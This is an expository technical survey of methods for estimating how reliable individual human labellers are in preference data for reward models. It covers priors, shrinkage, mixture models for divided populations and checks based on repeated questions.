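### Users who sometimes click at random

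In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) model chatbot users who choose between two replies to their own questions. They assume that a user pays attention with probability η and otherwise guesses at random. An η of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9, because half of the guesses are right. This version can't represent a user who reverses answers, since the worst user it allows always guesses.

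Users ask different questions, so the usual agreement between labellers is not available. Cai and Li therefore have two language models of different strength write the replies. If model A's reply is better with probability μ, a user should pick it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user picks model A's reply 62% of the time. Dividing 0.12 by 0.24 gives an η of 0.5. The calculation uses only how often the user prefers each model, not the content of the replies.

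The users' choices alone can't determine μ. If everyone picks model A's reply 60% of the time, μ may be 0.6 with all users fully attentive, or 1 with users paying attention only 20% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ. With 30 examples and an estimate of 0.74, the 95% interval for μ runs from about 0.58 to 0.90, so the η of the user above could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. An error in μ changes every user's η by the same factor, apart from the cap at 1, so it has little effect on the users' ranking.

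The estimate for one user is also imprecise. With 50 answers, the standard error of this user's η would be about 0.29 even if μ were known exactly. A larger difference between the models reduces the error. With μ at 0.98, the standard error for a user who pays attention half the time would be about 0.13.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 answers each. When a simulated user paid attention, a reward model determined which reply was better. Cai and Li used EM to estimate attentiveness, kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and trained a language model on their choices. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original one.

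| μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, filtering did not help, because attentive and careless users both picked each model half the time. The other rows show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Attentive simulated users made no mistakes on close calls, which favours a label-error model.

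The method also assumes that everyone asks a similar mix of questions. If μ is 0.74 overall but 0.6 for programming questions, a fully attentive user who asks only about programming appears to have an η of 0.42. Cai and Li suggest grouping questions by topic, which would require a separate μ for each group.

In *E3mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a similar model for 35,639 human comparisons of the emotion in videos. Labellers could also answer that two videos were similar, so a labeller who guesses picks each of the three answers a third of the time. A prior centred on a reliability of about 0.83 keeps estimates based on few answers from becoming extreme. The researchers set the scale with 383 videos that volunteers had already rated directly.

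For one type of emotion, they hid the ratings of about 95% of these videos and recovered scores from new comparisons. The recovered scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the hidden ratings. This supports the scores but doesn't separately test the reliability estimates, which Gao and colleagues caution are not an independent measure of accuracy.

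## Labellers with few answers, and neural reward models

Estimates of β also need a prior when labellers have given few answers. Some of the datasets described earlier have only about 20 answers per labeller or one label per pair, and maximum likelihood often fails on so little data.

### Adding a prior

Suppose a labeller answers five questions, each with a utility gap of 1, and picks the better option every time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite, as it is for any perfect record. This is common, since a labeller with a β of 1 has a 21% chance of getting all five right. The same labeller has a 12% chance of getting at least three wrong, which makes the estimate negative, or zero if the fit doesn't allow negative coefficients.

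A prior describes which values of β are plausible before the labeller has answered anything. Suppose ln β follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Half of all labellers then have a β above 1, and 95% have one between 0.38 and 2.7. With five right answers out of five, the estimate is the β that maximises

5·ln(1/(1 + exp(−β))) − (ln β)²/(2 × 0.5²)

The first term favours a large β, and the second penalises values far from 1. They balance at about 1.4.

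| Answers | Correct | Maximum likelihood | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | infinite | 1.41 |
| 20 | 20 | infinite | 2.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.39 | 1.33 |

The prior matters less as answers accumulate, but it still dominates after five. The 95% interval for a labeller with five right answers runs from about 0.5 to 3.4. This interval is higher than the prior's, but almost as wide in proportion.

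Centring the prior on 1 also fixes the scale that comparisons leave open.

### Estimating the spread between labellers

A developer rarely knows in advance that the standard deviation should be 0.5, but can estimate it from the whole pool. In a hierarchical model, each labeller's ln β comes from a shared distribution, and the fit estimates that distribution's standard deviation, s, along with the other parameters. If s is close to 0, the result is the pooled fit. If s is very large, each labeller's coefficient depends almost entirely on their own answers.

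Between these extremes, the estimate of a labeller's ln β is roughly a weighted average of the value from their own answers and the group mean. The weight on their own answers is

w = s² / (s² + V)

where V is the sampling variance of the labeller's own estimate. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. For a labeller with a β of 1 who answers questions with known gaps of 1, V is about 5 divided by the number of answers. If s is 0.5, the labeller's own answers get a weight of 20% after 5 answers, 50% after 20 and 77% after 67, the median in the Community Alignment dataset.

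Shrinkage lowers the average error across the pool, but it can make the estimate worse for an unusual labeller. For example, an expert who has given only five answers gets a reliability estimate close to the pool average.

### Averaging over the unknown utilities

These examples assume the utility gaps are known. In a joint fit the utilities are also estimated, partly from the labeller's own answers. If only one labeller has compared A with C and she picks A, the fit puts A above C because of her choice, then counts that choice as correct and raises her β. If she judges five pairs that share no options and that nobody else has seen, all five answers will match the fitted utilities, whatever she picks.

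A fully Bayesian method avoids this by putting a prior on the utilities as well and averaging over all the values they might have. If the gap between A and C is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the probability that she picks A is

½ × 1/(1 + exp(−β)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(β)) = ½

whatever her β. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her β, and the estimate stays at the prior. If a second labeller also picks A, their agreement is evidence that both are fairly consistent, because two random labellers would agree only half the time.

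With more than a few options, the exact average takes too long to compute, so programs usually approximate it with random samples. Once the utilities are fixed, each labeller's β depends only on that labeller's answers and the prior, so a program can sample the coefficients one at a time.

### A Bayesian method for rater quality

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents BBQ, a method that puts priors on both the options and the labellers. It measures a labeller's quality by q, the probability that they make an informed choice instead of guessing, so q describes attention rather than β. Informed choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which option i beats option j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), where λ is the exponential of the utility.

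BBQ uses expectation–maximisation. It first calculates the probability that each answer was informed:

g = q·y / (q·y + (1 − q)/2)

where y is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the labeller made. If q is 0.8, an answer with y = 0.73 was informed with probability 0.85, and one with y = 0.27 with probability 0.68. BBQ then updates the labeller's quality and the options' scores:

new q = (sum of g over the labeller's answers + a − 1) / (n + a + b − 2)

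new λ(i) = (sum of g over i's wins + c − 1) / (sum over i's comparisons of g/(λ(i) + λ(j)) + d)

Here n is the number of answers the labeller gave, and a, b, c and d come from the priors. No round lowers the posterior probability of the estimates, but the method can stop at a local optimum.

Setting a to 9 and b to 3 has the same effect as ten earlier answers, eight of them informed. If the scores stay fixed, a labeller whose five answers all have y = 0.73 then gets a q of 0.82, and one whose five answers all have y = 0.27 gets 0.73. Without the prior, their estimates would go to 1 and 0. BBQ looks for the single most probable set of scores and qualities rather than averaging over the scores, so a labeller's answers can still inflate the estimate of that labeller's quality.

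Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with a pooled Bayesian fit and with Crowd-BT, which also estimates each labeller's accuracy. They repeatedly resampled the raters and recorded how often each method ranked the right item first.

| Data | Pooled Bayesian fit | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (language models) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| ConHa (image compression) | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
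| IHQ (image compression), all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened raters only | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Screening the raters helped the pooled fit about as much as modelling their quality did. The rest of the ranking hardly changed. With all raters on IHQ, Kendall's τ was 0.9211 for BBQ and 0.9205 for the pooled fit, so BBQ was better mainly at choosing between the top contenders. For ConHa, the item that came first in the full dataset counted as correct, so that row measures stability more than correctness.

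When there were few raters, or few answers from each, BBQ did about as well as the pooled fit. It needed several answers from each of several raters to tell them apart. The prior prevents wild estimates from sparse data, but it can't make up for missing information about individual raters. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells rankings and evaluations of raters and funded the study that produced the IHQ data.

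### Shrinking individual rating scales

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to the way people use a rating scale. The abbreviation stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from a reward model that has already learned from everyone's pooled preferences. For each person, it fits a straight line to ratings from 0 to 100 that it has set aside for this purpose:

rating = slope × learned reward + offset + noise

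It then shrinks each person's slope and offset towards the group average, using the weight formula above.

Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that records who gave each rating. For 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage, a total reduction of 8.58%.

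With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the common line, but with five or more it did better. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings to match the common line. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28% of the people, and Raj recommends checking whether it does so for minority groups.

PEBS also borrows information from the group, but it needs calibration data, for which each person has to supply direct ratings as well as comparisons. It doesn't need an answer key, because the reward model's scores take the place of known utilities.

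We also learn little about β from its results. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and offsets have no effect on comparisons. The slope is more closely related to β, but someone who uses only the middle of the scale can have a small slope and still choose very consistently. PEBS doesn't change the order of any two replies as long as the slope is positive, and its accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without shrinkage. On MultiPref, which contains preference judgements, the prediction error fell by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted a reduction of 18%.

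### Putting β into a neural reward model

So far each option has had its own utility. A neural reward model instead calculates the reward from the text of a reply, so it can score replies that nobody has compared. To give each labeller a coefficient, a developer multiplies the reward difference by it in the loss for each comparison:

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β_k(r(w) − r(l)))))

where β_k is the coefficient of labeller k, and r(w) and r(l) are the learned rewards of the chosen and rejected replies. Setting every β_k to 1 gives the usual loss.

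The network can make it possible to compare the reliability of labellers who have never judged the same pair. Suppose Maya and Tom compare correct answers with wrong ones on different arithmetic questions. Maya picks the correct answer 80% of the time and Tom 60%. If the network gives every such pair about the same reward difference, Maya's β must be 3.4 times Tom's, just as if they had judged the same pair.

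This fails if Maya judges only computer code and Tom judges only poetry. The network can distinguish code from poetry, so it can fit Tom's inconsistent choices by making all the poems closer in reward. Giving Tom a lower β would fit his choices equally well, so the data can't show whether Tom is noisy or the poems are similar in quality.

A flexible network can also memorise mistakes. If most pairs have only one label, the network can give the chosen reply the higher reward almost every time. Every labeller then looks consistent, because the rewards fit the noise that β should account for. The loss makes this worse, since raising β lowers the loss further whenever the chosen reply has the higher reward. A developer can limit the problem by stopping training early, or by fitting β on comparisons held out from training, which need no answer key. Neither remedy helps with Maya's code and Tom's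 poems.

Averaging over the unknown reward is also much harder with a neural network. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximating the average, for example with an ensemble of networks, and call this a significant engineering challenge.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, simplify the problem by keeping most of the network fixed. They remove the final layer of a pretrained language model, treat its output as a list of features, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The coefficient that multiplies the reward difference depends on the labeller's context, x, which might include age or gender:

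β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

The developer chooses the functions ψ, and the algorithm fits the weights γ and the reward weights by alternating small gradient steps between them. The first function has no fitted weight, which sets the scale.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three reward weights and two γ's, all between 0.25 and 0.5. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. But their average width was 2.5 with 200 comparisons and 1.3 with 600, which is too wide to reliably establish even the sign of a weight.

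Making β depend on context helps when labellers give few answers, because it pools data from people with the same context and gives new labellers a coefficient before they answer anything. But a careful person and a careless one of the same age and gender get the same β. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants, including age, gender and education, predicted their slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This suggests that demographic data are a poor substitute for individual estimates, although the test used ratings rather than choices.

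Little published work seems to fit a separate β for each labeller inside a neural reward model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes such a coefficient in its model of preference labelling, but it relies on calibration questions, which it calls golden questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β with the reply instead of the labeller. It also describes earlier work that adjusts β to the difficulty of the task, estimated from signals such as clicks and time spent.

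Other recent methods for language models estimate label errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses comparisons that several people have labelled, and estimates how often each person gives each answer, given the true preference. *REALM* (2026) estimates reliability while it fine-tunes the language model, and reports better results than inferring the correct labels first and then training on them. This result supports joint estimation in general, but doesn't show how well individual β's would work.

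### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of β can also help a developer decide who should answer the next question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this choice, assuming that every labeller's β is already known. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each labeller, it calculates how accurate that distribution would be after one more answer from them, averaged over the possible rewards and answers. It then asks the labeller with the highest average accuracy.

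As in the earlier example of the three professors, the labeller with the highest β is not always the best choice. Suppose we know that A is better than C, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A labeller with a β of 10 picks A over 99% of the time in both cases, so one answer reduces the variance of our estimate of the gap by only 0.3% on average. A labeller with a β of 2 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 98% if it is 2, so one answer reduces the variance by 13%. If instead A is equally likely to be better or worse than C by 1, one answer from the first labeller removes almost all of the variance, while one from the second removes only 58%.

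Barnett and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation about recommending restaurants. The algorithm could query 21 labellers, with coefficients from 0 to 4, and had to estimate how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness mattered. It began with highly consistent labellers, to determine the direction of each preference, and moved to noisier ones as its estimates became more certain. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than those of an algorithm that always queried the most consistent labeller.

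The advantage of a noisier labeller depends on the algorithm knowing β, which sets how noisy the labeller is. If β is unknown, an occasional mistake may mean that the options are close or that the labeller is careless. Barnett and colleagues leave estimating β alongside the reward to future work.

Freedman and colleagues extend the choice to many steps ahead. At each step, their system simulates possible futures to decide whether to recommend something or ask a labeller a question. In tests on 20 paper-recommendation problems, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the system could decide when to ask but not which labeller to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference.

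The coefficients were known in these tests too. Freedman and colleagues note that their planner could treat β as another unknown, but that this would add possibilities and make the problem harder to solve. For example, if each of three labellers could have any of ten coefficients, there would be 1,000 times as many possibilities. They suggest estimating the coefficients from a shared pair beforehand, but the planner then treats those estimates as exact.

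Such errors can persist because the estimates affect who gets the next question. If a labeller gets three of the first five questions wrong, maximum likelihood estimates their β as zero when β cannot be negative. The algorithm would then stop asking that person, so no later answers could correct the estimate. With the prior from the start of this section, the estimate would be 0.76 instead. Freedman and colleagues also warn that if biased estimates of β correlate with education or cultural background, the system may ask some groups too rarely and miss their perspectives.

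## When labellers disagree for reasons other than noise

Some groups can receive low estimates of β even when their members answer carefully and the developer has plenty of data. The joint fit assumes that all labellers have the same utilities, so persistent disagreement can only appear as a low or negative β for some labellers.

### How dissent lowers a coefficient

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A, a formal reply, and 30% prefer B, a friendly one. Every labeller has a β of 2 and values their favourite 1 unit more than the other reply, so they each pick their favourite 88% of the time.

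The log-odds of picking A are 2 for the majority and −2 for the minority. If the fit sets the gap between A and B to 1, the majority get a coefficient of 2 and the minority get −2. This matches the data perfectly, but it implies that the minority see that A is better and pick B anyway.

If coefficients can't be negative, the likelihood is highest when A is ahead and the minority have a coefficient of 0. Their answers then have no effect on the utilities, as if they had chosen at random. A pooled fit would at least count their votes. A wins 65% of all the choices, so the pooled estimate of the gap is 0.63, which reflects the disagreement.

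Partial dissent also lowers a labeller's coefficient. A labeller with a β of 2 might share the majority's view on 80% of pairs and hold the opposite view on the other 20%, with a gap of 1 on every pair. She would agree with the fitted ranking in 73% of her answers, so the fit would give her a coefficient of 0.99. Her answers would carry about half the weight of those from an equally careful labeller who always shares the majority's view, even on pairs where the two have the same preference.

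### Biases that labellers share

Labellers can also get high coefficients by making the same mistake. Suppose one reply in every pair is better by 1, and the better reply is the longer one in half of the pairs. A careful labeller with a β of 1 judges only quality and picks the better reply 73% of the time. The other labellers also have a β of 1, but they add 1.5 to the value of the longer reply. They see a gap of 2.5 when the better reply is longer, and prefer the worse reply by 0.5 when the better one is shorter. Overall, they pick the better reply 65% of the time.

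If the biased labellers are numerous enough to determine the utilities, the joint fit gives them a coefficient of 1 and the careful labeller one of about 0.3. The most accurate person in the pool gets the lowest coefficient because β measures agreement with the fitted consensus. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the ranking. Calibration questions with the same mix of long and short right answers would correct it, giving the careful labeller a coefficient of 1 and the others about 0.6.

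Labellers could plausibly share a bias towards long answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists length hacking among the common failures and attributes it to bias in the reward model combined with too little regularisation. That shows language models can easily exploit length, but not that labellers share the bias. AI judges from the same developer, such as the two in Xu and colleagues' panel, may also share biases.

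### Reliability that changes with the question

Even when labellers agree about what is good, a single β may describe them badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let β depend on the question as well as the labeller.

Suppose a programmer has a β of 3 for questions about code and 0.3 for medical questions, and a doctor has the reverse. Each answers equal numbers of both, and in every question one option is better by 1. Both labellers pick the better option 76% of the time, so a fit with a single β per labeller gives each of them about 1.17. If they then disagree about two medical answers that differ by 1, this fit treats them as equally likely to be right. With their true β values for medical questions, the odds are about 15 to 1 in favour of the doctor.

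A developer can give each labeller a separate coefficient for each topic, but this takes far more data. With five topics, the median labeller in Community Alignment would have only about 13 comparisons on each. In the earlier shrinkage example, that would cut the weight on the labeller's own answers from 77% to 40%.

Each topic also has its own undetermined scale, so the comparisons can show that the doctor is ten times as consistent as the programmer about medicine, but not that the doctor is more consistent about medicine than about code.

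Because of this ambiguity, a question's difficulty does little harm when it affects all labellers equally. If a technical question halves every labeller's β, the fitted utility gaps shrink and the ratios between labellers' βs stay the same. Difficulty distorts these ratios only when it affects some labellers more than others, as it does when they differ in expertise.

Fatigue changes β during a session. If a labeller's β falls from 2 to 0.5 halfway through, a single coefficient fitted to the whole session comes out at about 1.1, which is too low for the early answers and too high for the late ones. The developer can fit a separate coefficient to each half, but this only isolates fatigue if the order of the questions varies between labellers. If everyone sees the same questions last, the developer can't tell whether the late answers are noisier because the labellers were tired or because the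 options were closer in value.

### How stable is a labeller's inconsistency?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not reflect a settled preference. They studied ratings from 0 to 100 of chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset and of how harmful prompts were in the PluriHarms dataset, so their results apply only indirectly to choices between pairs.

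The first measure of inconsistency was whether a labeller's ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms and 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM, though a robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs gave 55%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Some of the inconsistencies in PRISM may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so in the rest people may have liked one reply better. In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the language model were all the same. The researchers judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", meaning ratings from people with no real preference. They judged another 14 to be preferences that people constructed on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind.

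PluriHarms also calculates an inconsistency ratio for each labeller on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm. This is the variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme, divided by the variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from everything that person rated. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do across themes.

Ghafouri and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to 2,216 of these ratios from 97 labellers. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance (0.036), differences between labellers accounted for about 11% (0.008), and the rest (0.026) was unexplained. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is "not a stable individual trait" that developers could predict.

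The result is a reason to be wary of relying on one β per labeller, but it doesn't show that labellers are equally reliable overall. Dividing by each person's baseline removes general differences in noisiness, which are much of what β measures. Differences between themes don't necessarily affect the ratios between labellers, because a theme may be harder for everybody. If individual labellers are better at some themes than others, the unexplained part would include those differences, along with chance variation in ratios based on as few as five ratings.

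The ratio can also make a discerning labeller look inconsistent. If two labellers have equal baselines, one who rates mild prompts about privacy at 10 and severe ones at 90 gets a higher ratio than one who rates them all at 80. The strongest practical lesson is that demographic screening won't find the unreliable labellers, which agrees with Raj's result for PRISM.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether a Bradley–Terry model with a parameter for each labeller could account for these inconsistencies. They accept that such models are available, but argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. A β of zero describes the first kind of answer reasonably well, but no value of β describes someone who reliably changes their answer when the wording changes.

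### One reward for a divided population

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies types of people with different rewards and proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several such models.

Adding a third reply, C, to the 70/30 example shows this. The majority put C one unit below B, and the minority put it one unit above B. A then beats B in 65% of all choices, and B beats C in 65%. Under a single Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add, so A would beat C 78% of the time, but the true figure is 69%.

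If 70% of labellers prefer one response in each pair and 30% prefer the other, the labels split in the same percentages as they would if all labellers agreed but reversed 30% of their labels by mistake. When the developer doesn't know who gave which label, the label-error model therefore fits the divided population perfectly, while treating the minority's preferences as mistakes.

With enough data, a single model fitted to comparisons from labellers with different preferences ranks the options by Borda count, the probability that a random labeller prefers an option to a random alternative from the dataset. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which also uses labellers' response times, describes the same outcome. Shirali and colleagues show that this ranking can favour mediocre options. In one example, a third of people give long summaries a reward of 4,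 medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short summaries, and the rest give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium summaries win the Borda count because they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes and how often. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions, and the top answer for 136.

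They propose ranking options by their average reward across people instead, but prove that this ranking can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. In the 70/30 example, A wins 65% of choices and has the higher average reward. If the majority's log-odds for A were 2.6 and the minority's were −8, A would still win 65% of choices, but B would have the higher average reward because the minority prefers it so strongly.

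Knowing who gave each label helps, but each labeller's choices still determine only the product of β and the utility gap. If we average these products, a group with twice the β gets twice the influence, even if its members feel no more strongly. To weight people equally, we therefore need a way to compare the strength of their preferences, which their choices don't provide.

Shirali and colleagues also examine a case where one person of every type labels each pair. Suppose two types have log-odds of 2 and −1 for A over B. Both labellers pick A 24% of the time and both pick B 9% of the time, so when they agree, the log-odds for A are 1, the sum of the two types' log-odds. A developer can therefore learn the average reward from the unanimous pairs alone, but in this example that means discarding two-thirds of the data. With more than three types, any loss of the kind they consider that trains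 the language model directly must discard every pair with disagreement to reach the right answer.

The paper tests this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeller, who prefer long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. When labels are scarce, the paper suggests fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

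### Finding hidden types of labeller

A developer who knows each labeller's type can easily fit a separate reward for each type. When the types are hidden, a mixture model can estimate them from the labellers' choices.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses expectation–maximisation to infer each labeller's type. The algorithm calculates how likely each labeller is to belong to each type, then trains one language model per type, weighting each labeller's answers by these probabilities. In the 70/30 example, one choice of B raises the probability that a labeller belongs to the minority from 30% to 76%. Siding with the minority on three separate pairs of this kind raises it to 99%.

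This works only if the developer has several linked answers from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the distribution of types isn't identifiable when each person makes only one binary comparison, however many people take part. In their counterexample, half the population has the opposite utilities to the other half, so every comparison splits 50/50 whatever the utilities are.

Asking people to choose the best of three options removes this ambiguity. The table shows three populations that give identical results on every pair. In the second and third, half the people have the utilities shown and half have the reverse.

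| Population | A over C | A chosen from three | B chosen from three | C chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = −1, and the reverse | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| A = 2, B = 0, C = −2, and the reverse | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

B is nobody's favourite in the divided populations, so people choose it less often the more strongly they disagree. Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in 2012. It needs only one choice from each person, among three or more options. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough, and that people's tastes don't affect which options they see.

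The theorem recovers the mix of types in the population, but not each labeller's type. It also doesn't separate taste from β, because each labeller's feature weights are multiplied by their β.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied binary comparisons from one person determine that person's preferences, so Raheja and Pochhi go too far in describing rankings of three or more options as necessary for identifying types. The number of comparisons required grows with the number of features in the reward, and would be very large for a realistic reward model. But two linked answers can be enough to reveal a simple split. In the third population above, someone who compares A with B and then B with C makes both choices in the same direction 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random labellers.

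The experiments suggest that three-way choices help only partly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per person. Their method correctly predicted the two opposites' preferences 52% and 55% of the time with binary choices, and 58% of the time for both with three-way choices. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true types known reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly with three-way choices, from 65% to 63%.

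In another test, 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 survey questions. Average accuracy across the countries was 73.5% with hidden types and 73.0% with one model for everybody. Britain, the smallest group, gained the most, from 68.1% to 71.0%, while accuracy fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico.

A mixture model can also measure consistency within each group. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) combines rankings with ratings and jointly estimates the number of groups and each group's size, preferences and level of consensus. One of its datasets comes from Japanese adults who rated and ranked types of sushi.

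If we add a coefficient for each labeller to such a model, the minority in the 70/30 example no longer look incompetent, because the fit compares them with one another. But each group then has its own undetermined scale, so we can't tell from the choices which group is more consistent. A labeller whose views match nobody else's may still look unreliable, and a set of careless labellers may look like a group with weak preferences.

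### The case for and against down-weighting

When labellers share a common standard, giving less weight to inconsistent ones is usually right. For example, everyone who compares the populations of two countries is trying to reach the same answer, and an honest but ignorant labeller loses nothing when better-informed people count for more. Such weights clearly improved the ranking when Jin and colleagues simulated labellers who shared utilities but differed greatly in reliability.

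Equal weights also favour labellers who choose more consistently. Suppose two groups of equal size want opposite things and care equally, but one has a β of 2 and the other has a β of 0.5, perhaps because its members are working in a second language. With a gap of 1 between the options, the first group picks its favourite 88% of the time and the second only 62%, so the first group's favourite wins 63% of all choices. A developer who knew the groups and their coefficients could correct this by dividing each group's log-odds by its β.

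When the joint fit assumes shared utilities, it instead gives the second group even less weight. This is most serious when developers use the reward to decide how a language model should treat contested subjects, because the minority's views disappear from training and the estimates make it look as if some labellers were merely careless.

Removing inconsistent labellers can also change the average view. In PluriHarms, labellers with below-median inconsistency ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed simulation, with five labellers per prompt, the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. These changes don't show which judgements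 were right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

A developer can't make this decision from anonymous binary labels alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such labels reveal the average preference on a pair but not how much of the disagreement is lasting. They also don't reveal how many people had no preference and chose only because they had to. When A wins 65% of choices, as many as 70% of people might have no preference, if forced choices split evenly. An option to abstain would reveal that share directly, but measuring lasting disagreement requires the same people to answer again.

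They suggest collecting more information when many people have no preference, personalising when disagreement lasts, and treating the remaining disagreement as noise. In their simulations, anonymous binary labels led to the right action barely more often than chance, while labels with both repeated answers and an abstain option did so reliably. They tested the rule only on data generated from their own model.

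Even if a developer knows exactly who disagrees and why, someone still has to decide how to combine the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues limit the loss of the worst-off group, measured against the model that would suit that group best. In the four-country test, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 to 1.73. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average and argue that weighting people unequally requires "strong justifications". But they call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A joint fit would give those people less weight if they disagree with the majority.

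## Checking the estimates without an answer key

A labeller can get a low β by being careless or by disagreeing with the majority, and the joint fit doesn't distinguish the two. A developer can tell them apart by looking for contradictions within one person's answers. Other checks test the fitted model as a whole.

### Asking the same question twice

A labeller who picks A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

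p² + (1 − p)²

A labeller who picks A 95% of the time gives the same answer to a repeated question about 91% of the time, and one who picks A 60% of the time does so only 52% of the time. Random clicking gives 50% agreement, so telling the second labeller from a random clicker would take about 2,400 repeated questions.

This check doesn't assume shared utilities, because it compares each labeller's answers only with their own. In the earlier example, 30% of labellers preferred the friendly reply, and a joint fit with no negative coefficients gave them a β of 0. They pick their favourite 88% of the time, so they would answer a repeated question the same way 79% of the time. Forty repeated questions would usually show that such a labeller isn't guessing. But self-agreement depends on β times the labeller's own utility gap, so people with strong preferences also look more consistent.

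Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose repeating questions to monitor preference labellers. Like Cai and Li, they assume that a labeller pays attention to a share η of the questions and guesses on the rest. Even an attentive labeller gives a random answer on the repeat with probability δ. The labeller's two answers then agree with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive labeller agrees 95% of the time, and one who pays attention to 80% of the questions agrees 86% of the time.

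The usual alternative is to have an expert label the same pairs. The labeller then agrees with the expert at a rate of ½ + ηc/2, where c is large only if both have clear preferences and usually favour the same reply. The number of questions needed grows roughly as 1/c², so if c is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 0.9, the expert check needs about nine times as many. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 answers per labeller.

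Repeated questions lose some of this advantage if attentive people often change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. In the second study, the 82 participants made their more frequent choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. They had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks probably explain few of the changes. A developer should therefore compare labellers on equally difficult pairs.

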